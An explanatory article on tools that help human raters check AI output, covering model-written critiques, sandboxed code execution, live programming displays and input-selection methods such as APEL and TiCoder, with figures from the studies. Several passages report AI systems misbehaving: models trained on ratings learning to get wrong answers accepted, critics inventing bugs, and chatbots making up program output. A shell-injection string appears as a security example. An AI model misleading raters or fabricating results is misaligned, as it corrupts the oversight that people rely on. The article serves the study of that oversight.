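# Verification tools for people who rate AI output: code execution, tests, search, calculators and checklists

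## Why raters need more than written critiques

Companies that build AI systems employ raters, people who read an output, such as an answer, a summary or a program, and score it, label it or say whether they prefer it to another output. Developers use these judgments to measure how good a system is and to train it to produce more of what raters approve.

Verification tools let raters check an output for themselves by running the code, looking up the source, recomputing the figure or going down a list of fixed questions. A critique, by contrast, is a text written by a model or a person that explains what is wrong with an output. Researchers have studied critiques a good deal, and their findings show why raters need more than that.

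### What happens to a rating

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives a typical rating task. A narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does the work himself. The question is where the story is set, and the model answers that it is a medieval kingdom. The answer looks fine until the passage's last two words, "Minecraft Steve", which place the story in a video game. The study's raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, and one who stopped reading early might well give this answer a 6.

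To train a system on such scores, developers first fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would judge an output. They then adjust the system by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), with the reward model supplying the rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that trial and error takes far more attempts than people could rate, so the reward model stands in for them. But the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes. If raters often gave a 6 to summaries that overlook the video game, it learns to give such summaries a 6.

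*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses three rewards to describe the problem. $R^*$ is what the developer wants, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person short of time. $R^{\text{train}}$ is a cheap automatic imitation of that person's verdict. Training increases $R^{\text{train}}$, which has the blind spots of $R^{\text{human}}$, and no step in training uses $R^*$.

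Wen and colleagues checked raters' judgments against gold labels, which are carefully established answers. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made raters more likely to accept wrong answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before and 65.1% after. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the incentive to convince raters applies wherever developers train on ratings.

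A parallel test on programs is a reason to be cautious about tools. The raters had ten minutes and could run each program on their own inputs, but the share of wrong verdicts still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

### The help that researchers first imagined

People can't rate some outputs, such as machine code or a folded protein, without help. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for these cases. Developers first train an agent on a narrow task that people can judge. That agent helps people judge a harder task, so they can train a more capable agent, and the process repeats. A user rating a novel might get a plot summary, a spelling and grammar check, and notes on how the characters develop. A user rating a research paper would have another agent review whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the text matches the results. In the proposal, agents could also provide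 background information, summarize large quantities of data, interpret an agent's internal workings, and solve sub-problems that the user has separated from the main task. The approach assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next.

Much of the help that raters can use is not criticism. A solved sub-problem or a spelling check can give them a result to compare with the output. OpenAI's experiments with this idea focused on prose.

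### What critiques achieved

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries and showed raters up to eight at a time. Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws. A stricter test used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. In one, soldiers take away a girl's mother, but in the original story they take her father. The critique pointed out the error, and the rater could confirm it by finding the line in the story. Overall, raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, give or take 5 points each, so even with help they missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

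McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with a model they called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one, so that they would know where the bugs were. CriticGPT's critiques covered substantially more of these bugs than other contractors' reviews did, even though the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took around fifty minutes per example, and could run the code and look up manuals. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' shortfall mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of the task.

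They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic raised a problem, a person reviewed the data again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviews without critiques led to similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

The same critics also invented problems. Contractors compared critiques on a form that included a "FAKE PROBLEM" question, and model-written critiques had many more fake problems and nitpicks than human ones. Critiques that contractors wrote by editing CriticGPT's drafts had fewer than the model's but more than the humans'. Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so reducing the fake problems tends to mean catching fewer real bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search procedure, but they did not know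 which balance would be best for training.

The problem persists in later models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 programming tasks, then asked five models, without giving them tests, whether the code met its description. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for a critique in the form of an explanation and a fix. The five included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a current model, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

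### Why the rater still has to decide

One sample from McAleese and colleagues is a short program that encrypts and decrypts a string. CriticGPT's first comment is that the program imports its encryption library under a risky name. Its second is that the program ignores the authentication tag, the piece of data that would reveal tampering with the message. Both read like comments from a competent reviewer. According to the caption, at least one of the comments describes a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't identify which. To find out, a rater has to check the library's documentation or run the code.

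Raters cannot settle such cases by relying on the critic's own confidence. Saunders and colleagues had their model score each critique for helpfulness. Two critiques of a summary of a story about a couple each claimed that the story gave no support for something in the summary. The model scored them 0.92 and 0.89, but a human labeler marked the first helpful and the second unhelpful. Telling them apart required going back to the story. Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation that a misleading critique of a good output may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

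Critiques can also help raters find flaws without helping them give the right rating, and training depends on the rating. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of programs for hard competition problems, in which one program passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the passing program, with critiques of both but no way to run either. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled a great many solutions to build the pairs but spent little computation on each critique. Saunders and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when raters compared two summaries. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but the gain from model-written ones was within the noise.

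Prose can still help raters. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable assistant about exam questions and about stories they had no time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These effects are large, but the experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and four people's answers in each result. The participants could question the assistant, compare its replies for consistency and apply their own judgment, which is a rough form of checking.

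Another response is to critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) explores this, on the reasoning that each further level gives the rater a more abstract and easier comparison to make. That may be true, but the rater still ends up with another opinion and has not seen the program run.

### What counts as a verification tool

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's example, an assistant claims that a maze has a way through and draws the path, which anyone can check by following the line. If the assistant claims that there is no way through, drawing one blocked path doesn't prove this, because another path may be open.

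Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 earlier results. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations showed no clear benefit of this kind. The tally deserves some suspicion, and is a weaker argument than the maze, because Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after the outcomes were published and counted Bowman's chat assistant among the five.

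Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Co-audit*, use the word "co-audit" for any tool-assisted way of double-checking AI-generated content, whether or not the tool itself uses AI. Verification tools are a narrower category because they must give the rater a result to check against or a fixed procedure for checking, not just an assistant's written opinion. An AI model may operate the tool, as when an AI code reviewer runs the program before writing its critique, but the rater gains something to check only if they see the result of the run as well as the critique.

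Running code, using a calculator and checking a proof mechanically each produce a new observation, such as what a program returns when given an empty list. The rater can usually trust the machine to carry out the operation correctly. Trusting that it was the right operation is much less safe, because a calculator will correctly multiply two figures even if they are the wrong ones.

Search retrieves existing evidence, so raters must trust whoever wrote the source and the search engine that ranked it above others. They also need to take some care, because a page can mention a claim without supporting it, and finding nothing may only mean that the query was poor.

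A checklist directs the rater's attention with a fixed list of specific questions, such as whether a summary names the setting or whether a program handles an empty input. It supplies no new facts, so the rater has to answer each question by some other means. The rater also has to trust that the list's author thought of everything that matters. Leike and colleagues saw this danger in their own scheme, where the user divides an evaluation into parts. If the division leaves out one aspect of the task, the agent in training may push that aspect in any direction.

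These kinds of tools overlap. A test suite produces observations by executing code, but someone chose the inputs and wrote the expected outputs, so the rater depends on that person much as they would on whoever wrote a checklist.

### Counting the mistakes

Four terms describe how ratings go wrong. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers alone, and a comparable rater judges the same answers with an assistant that calls each one right or wrong. According to the gold labels, 60 of the answers are right and 40 are wrong. The figures below are invented.

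| Gold label | Assistant's verdict | Answers | Mistakes, rater alone | Mistakes, rater with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | "Right" | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Right | "Right" | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Right | "Wrong" | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| All | | 100 | 22 | 19 |

A missed error is a wrong output that the rater accepts as right. Of the 40 wrong answers, the rater misses 16 alone and 12 with the assistant. A false alarm is a right output, or part of one, that a rater or a model flags as wrong. Of the 60 right answers, the rater flags 6 alone and 7 with the assistant. The bugs that CriticGPT hallucinates are also false alarms.

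Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. On the 20 answers where the assistant is wrong, the rater's mistakes rise from 5 to 13. Under-reliance means failing to use help that is right. On the other 80 answers, where the assistant is right, the rater overrules it 6 times.

The drop from 22 mistakes to 19 looks like a modest success, though the assistant alone would have made only 20. The totals also don't show the eight extra mistakes on answers the assistant got wrong. Those eight could do more harm in training data than their number suggests, because they follow the assistant's pattern of errors, and McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent new biases in the labels may degrade training.

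Real raters show the same pattern. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the assistant's judgment, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the examples where the assistant was wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had filled in, and those with a more favorable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference.

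## Running the code that is being judged

A rater who only reads a program has to predict what it will do, and people are often bad at this. *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that calls web services, reports a small test in which annotators looked at generated code and judged whether it could run successfully. Their answers matched an automatic check based on execution 55% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.05 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed closely with each other, so a second opinion would not have exposed the problem. They did much better on narrow questions about whether the code called the right server, used the right address on it and sent the right type of request. Their combined answers to those questions had a kappa of 0.90 with the machine's.

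A rater's confidence is also a poor guide to whether their judgment is right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines stating a condition that should hold when the program reaches them. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they missed about half of the errors, and they reported similar confidence in both cases.

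### From the model's answer to the vote

BigCodeArena is a public website where people compare programs written by two AI models. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, describe how it works. A user types a request, two models whose names the user can't see each write a program, and the platform then goes through these steps:

1. It finds the code in each answer. Models label a block of code with its language, and the platform uses the label to help choose one of eight environments. These include a plain web page, React (a framework for web interfaces), PyGame (for games) and a general interpreter that runs ordinary scripts.
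2. It reads the lines that name the outside libraries the program needs and installs any that are missing. The interpreter starts with 101 popular Python packages already in place, which saves time.
3. It runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code away from other systems. Each run gets a fresh sandbox, so leftovers from an earlier program can't affect it. Limits on time and memory stop a program that would otherwise loop forever.
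4. It shows the two results side by side. A result may be a working page, a game, a chart, some printed text or an error message.
5. The user tries out the programs by clicking, typing and scrolling, and can edit the code and run it again.
6. The user votes for one program, for a tie or for "both bad", and can add separate judgments on qualities such as correctness and efficiency. Only then does the platform reveal which models wrote the programs.

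One user asked for an event planner with an RSVP system. The user entered a date, time, video link and placeholder name, and checked that the form accepted them. The user then called the design boring and asked for emojis and brighter colors. In the new version, the user entered a more detailed event and checked that it appeared in the list of upcoming events. A rater who only read the code would have had to trace each of these actions through the program.

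Neither result appears until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Otherwise the rater would look at the faster one while waiting for the other, and might come to prefer it because it arrived first, even though a model's response time has nothing to do with the quality of its code. But the delay may also keep the rater from learning that a program is slow, because one that takes a second to run and one that takes twenty appear at the same moment.

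Asking a chatbot to run code is no substitute for running it in a sandbox. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which users asked for the result of running a program and the model made one up. Made-up output is worse than no output because it looks like evidence. In other conversations, the model said it could not run code. Some assistants do have an interpreter, but a rater who relies on one needs to see a record of the run.

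A real sandbox also has limits. BigCodeArena instructs its models to put the whole program in a single file and to avoid terminal input and web services that require an access key. These rules make the programs easy to run but exclude a good deal of ordinary software. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) list other obstacles in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. Some code needs particular hardware or exact software versions that are hard to work out from the code, and some is only a fragment of a larger program. A crash may therefore be caused by the sandbox, and a rater who counts every crash as a bug will wrongly penalize programs that would have worked elsewhere.

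### The votes on BigCodeArena

Over five months starting in February 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations in 10 programming languages from more than 500 internet addresses. Ten models supplied the programs. Most users were unpaid members of the public, but Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. To rank the models, they used only the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code had run.

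Filtering for execution matters because people don't always run code when they have the choice. *Prompt Programming* (2025) studied students working with an AI model who could ask for the code it generated to be run, and did so roughly 65–70% of the time. They were much more likely to run correct code than incorrect code. The paper treats this as a sign of good judgment, and it may be, if the students recognized bad code and moved on. The same habit is risky in a rater, who could reject a working program because it looks odd, without ever running it.

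People who ran code on BigCodeArena usually tested it only briefly. Zhuo and colleagues analyzed 5,557 recorded sessions in which a user interacted with a page or game, and found that 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to see that a button does nothing, but it leaves little time to try unusual inputs.

BigCodeArena has no controlled comparison of human votes with and without execution. Every vote in the filtered set comes from a conversation in which code ran, and no second group judged the same pairs from the code alone. Zhuo and colleagues argue for execution partly from earlier research and partly from examples. In one example, two models each wrote a photo gallery website. Both programs looked reasonable as code, but only one produced a working grid of sharp images.

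To check the quality of the votes, two experts relabeled 470 of the conversations, running all the code and spending up to ten minutes on each comparison. The experts agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Many disagreements were over pairs in which both programs ran but handled inputs or errors differently. This is decent evidence that people who run code reach similar verdicts, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, since the annotators in *SCCGBench* also agreed with each other while doing little better than chance.

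*SCCGBench* comes closer to the missing comparison because it compares judgments made by eye with a result from running the code, but it has no group of raters who ran the code themselves. A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge the same programs with or without a sandbox, then score both groups against gold labels. The benefit is probably smaller than the gallery example suggests, since the raters whom the trained model misled in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues could also run the code.

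### Execution results for AI judges

Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 AI judges, models that give a verdict in place of a human rater, on pairs of programs that people had voted on in BigCodeArena. Each model chose the first program, the second or a tie, once from the code alone and once with the execution results, which could include printed output, error messages and screenshots. The score is the percentage of verdicts that matched the human vote. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%.

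| AI judge | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with people more often when they had the execution results. The exceptions were the two InternVL3 models, open models that process both text and images. The scores by topic suggest that screenshots are a more likely cause than execution results in general. The larger model's score fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem-solving tasks, where a program often just prints its answer. The smaller model followed the same pattern. Zhuo and colleagues also suspect that some models handle a mixture of text and images unreliably. Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, so the figures are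 a poor guide to what a current judge would gain. But extra evidence can make a judge worse, which is a reason to measure its effect on each judge before relying on it.

Even the best score left a third of the votes unmatched. Part of the gap comes from the voters, since the two experts who relabeled the conversations also disagreed with some of their votes. Another part probably comes from the screenshots, which showed only the program's opening state. A screenshot of the event planner shows a form, but an AI judge has to use the form to learn whether a new event appears in the list.

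Agreement may also have risen because screenshots gave the judge more of the information available to the human voters, who had access to the running programs. That agreement could improve even where the voters had chosen an attractive page that did the wrong thing. These scores measure how well a judge predicts people's preferences, and the benchmark has no separate gold label for correctness.

### Seeing values inside a running program

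A program's final output is sometimes not enough to judge whether its code is correct. Suppose a program should find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a string and, if several pairs tie, return the one that comes first in the alphabet. Given "agagtctc", it returns "tc". The correct answer is "ag", which also occurs twice and comes first alphabetically. A rater who sees only the output could miss the error, because no pair occurs more often than "tc". A rater who also sees the program's running count of each pair can easily spot the tie.

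Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, used this task to test live programming, in which the editor shows such values beside each line of code and updates them after every edit. Of the 17 participants, most of them students, eight had this display. The other nine had a button that ran the code and a panel that showed its output, so they could see intermediate values only by adding print statements and running the program again. Since both groups could run the code, the experiment compares easy and laborious ways of inspecting these values.

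Each participant had ten minutes per task and a fixed set of five AI suggestions. None of the five solved the letter-pair task correctly. Two of the five were right in the second task, which involved calculating statistics from a table about dogs.

Three of the nine participants without the display accepted a wrong program in the letter-pair task, which Ferdowsi and colleagues count as over-reliance. One of the three never ran the code. The other two ran only one suggestion, on the input provided, and didn't notice the tie. One of these two trusted a comment that wrongly described the program as settling ties alphabetically. None of the eight participants with the display made this mistake. Five found the problem by looking at intermediate values, and the other three by reading the code and trying their own inputs.

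In the dog task there were three cases of under-reliance, again all among participants without the display. These participants ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. One kept adding print statements and rerunning the suggestions, then said, "I forgot which ones looked decent."

Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live programming can reduce both kinds of failure, but the numbers are too small to establish this. In each task, three of nine people failed in one group and none of eight in the other, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.206). A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. The six failures came from only five people, because one participant failed both tasks. The observations of what people did are more persuasive, and suggest that people look at fewer values when looking at each one takes more work.

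The effect on effort was clearer, though only in one task. In the dog task, people with the display reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. They spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they read the suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group. In the letter-pair task, reported load did not differ significantly. Ferdowsi and colleagues think debugging took up most of the effort there. The display can also create more work by revealing a bug, since all the participants who had it tried to fix the faulty program, while a third of the others did not.

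The study's editor used an AI model that predates ChatGPT's successors, and current models make fewer simple mistakes. The letter-pair bug is still a fair example of what a rater has to catch, because the program runs without crashing and returns a plausible answer.

### What a run leaves hidden

Liu and colleagues measured how well developers judge the correctness, efficiency and security of code. They built pairs of programs in which one was better according to an objective check, then had three developers from a team of 18 judge each pair and took the majority verdict. The objective check was extensive testing for correctness, a count of the processor instructions each program used for efficiency, and a static analyzer for security, which searches code for known weaknesses without running it.

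The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security figure needs care. Liu and colleagues gave half a point whenever the developers had no preference, and the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Undoing the half points gives a more informative picture:

| Property | Chose the better program | No preference | Chose the worse program | Reported accuracy |
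|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

When the developers compared programs for security, they rarely chose the worse one, but they saw no difference in most pairs. When they compared efficiency, they usually chose one, and in about one pair in five they chose the slower program. The efficiency judgments could do more harm in training data, because a model learns something false from a wrong preference and little from a tie.

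The developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task, and longer on efficiency and security than on correctness. They never reported low confidence. According to their notes, they could check correctness by manual testing, but efficiency and security were hard to assess without specialist knowledge, which explains part of the gap between the scores. The scores aren't broken down by whether people ran the code or only read it, so we can't tell from them how much running it helped. The individual cases show why an ordinary run would often have revealed nothing.

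In one security pair, both programs look up a process on the computer by its identification number, and they do the same job when given a normal number. The first uses the Python function `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the shell, the part of the system that interprets typed commands. The second uses `subprocess.run` to call the lookup program directly. If an attacker enters `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number, the first program's shell runs it and deletes files, while the second program treats it as harmless text. All three developers preferred the first program. A rater who already suspected the flaw could confirm it by entering hostile input in a sandbox, but a normal run would give no reason to suspect it.

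A static analyzer is a better tool for finding security weaknesses, at least the ones it knows about. AI judges from 2024 were also good at this. The best one in the study scored 99.5% on security, where the weaknesses often involve recognizable function calls. But no AI judge scored above 68.9% on correctness, and the developers did much better.

Small inputs can hide differences in efficiency because even a slow program finishes them quickly. In one pair, the first program's work grows in proportion to the input number $n$, and the second's grows with $\sqrt{n}$. For an input of 100, they take roughly 100 and 10 steps, and both seem to finish instantly. For an input of one trillion, they take roughly a trillion and a million steps, and the rater would notice the difference. Liu and colleagues measured speed on inputs chosen to strain the programs.

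Some differences between programs do not show in their output. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts rate 2,944 pairs of programs that differed in commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into separate parts), readability or complexity. Both programs in a pair solved the task, and a rater could not learn which had the more useful comments by running them.

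Running code exposes correctness better than any other property, but only if the input triggers the bug. In one task used by Liu and colleagues, the program sometimes has to count the lower-case letters whose character codes are odd. All three developers overlooked the words "lower-case" and misjudged the pair. A program that wrongly counts capitals as well still gives the right answer for any text without them, so the rater has to think of including a capital letter to expose the bug.

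## Choosing inputs that let a rater judge a program by its output

A tool can supply an input that exposes a bug, so the rater only has to know what the program should return. People who can't read code often know that.

Suppose a user asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A program in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could approve this code. But if the database contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat, the program returns "Alice". Neither student has both pets, so a rater can see the mistake without knowing SQL.

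*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce APEL, a method that searches for such inputs automatically.

### From the rater's answer to the most probable program

APEL starts with a list of candidate programs for the same request. Zhong and colleagues built theirs by sampling 20 programs from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with each of 200 prompts. They discarded programs that didn't run, merged those that returned the same outputs on 1,000 random databases, and kept the 16 most frequent candidates. The more often Codex had produced a candidate, the higher its prior probability, which is the chance that it is correct before anyone has checked.

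APEL then runs the candidates on a small made-up database. The rater sees the request, the database and up to six different outputs, and picks the right output or "none of the above". The programs themselves stay hidden. Leaving out the symbols for the request and the individual rater, APEL updates the probability of each program $s$ with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(s \mid i, r) \propto p(s)\, p(r \mid s(i))$$

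Here $i$ is the input, $s(i)$ is the program's output on it, and $r$ is the rater's choice. The last term is the probability that the rater would choose $r$ if $s(i)$ were the right output. APEL multiplies each program's prior by this term, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Because raters make mistakes, APEL lowers the probability of programs whose output differs from the rater's choice instead of eliminating them.

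To choose the input, APEL estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about which program is correct. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_s p(s) \log_2 p(s)$$

Two equally likely programs have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain program has 0 bits. The expected information gain of an input is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

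$$\mathrm{IG}(i) = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid i, r))\big]$$

### Four candidates and a fallible rater

Consider an invented request: "How old is the youngest person in section A?" A model has written four different programs:

- P1 (probability 0.4) returns the lowest age in the whole table.
- P2 (0.3) returns the lowest age in section A, which is correct.
- P3 (0.2) returns the age in the first row.
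- P4 (0.1) returns the highest age in section A.

Their entropy is 1.85 bits. The table shows what each program returns on four small databases and the information gain if the rater always picks the right output.

| Database rows, in order | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eren, 26, section A | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 0 bits |
| Dana, 19, section B; Eren, 26, section A | 19 | 26 | 19 | 26 | 0.97 bits |
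| Dana, 19, section B; Eren, 26, section A; Finn, 31, section A | 19 | 26 | 19 | 31 | 1.30 bits |
| Gus, 40, section B; Dana, 19, section B; Eren, 26, section A; Finn, 31, section A | 19 | 26 | 40 | 31 | 1.85 bits |

All four programs return the same output on the one-row database, so the rater's answer can't help choose between them. On the two-row database, programs with a total probability of 0.6 return 19 and programs with a total of 0.4 return 26. The gain is $-0.6 \log_2 0.6 - 0.4 \log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97$ bits. On the four-row database, each program returns a different output, so the rater's answer removes all the uncertainty, but the rater has more rows to read and more outputs to choose from.

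Now suppose the rater picks the right output only 90% of the time. Shown the two-row database, the rater picks 26. P1 returned 19, so its weight becomes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. P2 returned 26, so its weight becomes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The weights of P3 and P4 become 0.02 and 0.09. Dividing by the total of 0.42 gives these probabilities:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
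| After the rater picks 26 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The correct program now has the highest probability, but P1 still has a probability of about one in ten because the rater may have made a mistake. A 10% error rate cuts the question's expected information gain by nearly half, from 0.97 to 0.51 bits.

APEL is designed to pick a program from a list, but a rater judging a single program could use the same calculation. If P1 were the program under review, one question would have lowered its chance of being correct from 0.40 to 0.10. The model would only have to write some alternatives for comparison.

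### Finding a small database

APEL searches for its databases by a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call "fuzz-then-drop":

1. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. Software testers call this use of random inputs fuzzing.
2. It drops a random 5% of the records. If the gain falls, it tries dropping a different 5%, up to 20 times, and settles for the best attempt if all of them lose information.
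3. It repeats the second step many times, then takes the most informative database it has found with no more than 30 records. If two are equally informative, it prefers the smaller.
4. It runs the whole search three times, keeps the best result, and removes any tables and columns that none of the candidates mention.

This doesn't guarantee the best possible database, and one search can take several minutes. Random data can also confuse people. A database might put the U.S. in Asia, or contain no values when the rater has to find the highest one. The two-row database above has a subtler flaw, because the rater has to find the youngest person in a section with only one member. APEL reduces these problems by copying individual values from an existing database. It also adds dummy programs to the candidates. One dummy returns nothing, and others are made by removing a filter or an operation such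 as "lowest" from a candidate. To tell the real candidates from the dummies, the search has to find databases on which the real ones return a result that depends on all their parts.

Zhong and colleagues first tested APEL with a simulated rater who always picked the right output. Codex's top-ranked program was correct for 72% of requests. With up to three questions per request, APEL raised this to 91%, close to the 94% of requests for which at least one candidate program was correct. The generated databases held an average of 10 records per request across all questions, while the original databases held 33,295. No human rater could look through tens of thousands of records, but shrinking the databases lost some information. With a single question, accuracy was 86% with the original databases and 81% with the generated ones.

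Another simulation used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. GPT-4 wrote the candidates, and its top choice was correct 64% of the time. Three questions chosen for information gain raised this to 77%, the highest accuracy possible with those candidates. Test strings chosen only because the top choice accepted them raised it to 68%, and these strings were about twice as long.

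### What non-programmers achieved

For the human study, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had not studied computer science or used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and then answered questions about 240 requests from SPIDER, a public dataset in which database experts had written an SQL program for each request. On average, 2.5 students looked at each request, each student answered 1.84 questions about it, and the databases they saw had about 8 records.

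Two of the researchers made the gold labels by answering APEL's questions about all 240 requests, which led them to correct 61 of the experts' programs. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each method found a correct program, and the percentage for which the candidate list contained one.

| Difficulty | Codex's favorite | Database experts | Students using APEL | Correct program on the list |
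|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 63% | 73% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 50% | 47% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students, who had never used SQL, matched the experts overall, doing worse on easy requests and better on hard ones. The comparison probably favors the students, because the experts had worked without a model's suggestions. The researchers also used APEL to find the experts' mistakes, so they were more likely to correct an error that APEL could expose than one it couldn't. However, they kept the original program whenever a request was ambiguous, and SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

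The experts' errors show why the choice of input matters. One SPIDER program that should find the youngest person returns a single name even when several people share the lowest age. Another, which should list singers with their number of concerts, leaves out singers who have given none. A rater can see these errors in the output only if the database contains such a tie or such a singer.

Individual students picked the right option only 72% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues eliminated every program whose output didn't match one randomly chosen student's answers, the favorite among the remaining programs was correct for 67% of requests. Pooling the students' answers raised this to 75%. The full method also estimated how often each student erred and how hard each subject area was, without using the gold labels. It gave more weight to students whose answers tended to match those of other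 students and Codex. Pooling works well if people make different mistakes, but if a request misleads them all in the same way, it makes the wrong program look more likely to be correct.

### Asking programmers to approve tests

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to Python functions. In its system, TiCoder, a model writes several candidate programs and proposes tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then asks the user about a test on which the candidates disagree.

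Suppose the function should return true only if a text consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder asks the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. If the user says no, TiCoder removes every candidate that returns true for that text. If the function isn't meant to handle such an input, the user can answer "undefined", and TiCoder removes nothing. In another version, users can supply the correct output when they reject a test.

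Tests that split the candidates evenly come first. TiCoder gives each test $t$ this score:

$$s_{\text{discr}}(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

$G_t^+$ is the set of remaining candidates that pass the test, and $G_t^-$ is the set that fail it. A test scores 1 if it splits the candidates evenly, and 0 if they all pass, they all fail, or no candidates remain.

In the earlier example, a test that uses the two-row database and expects 26 would score 1, because two programs pass it and two fail. The score doesn't depend on how probable each program is. TiCoder also assumes the user's answers are correct, so a single mistake permanently removes the correct program.

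The score ignores candidate programs that crash, which sometimes leads to a wasted question. In one case, the top-ranked test was an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73. But the function was not meant to handle an empty list, so the answer would be "undefined" and all 80 programs would remain.

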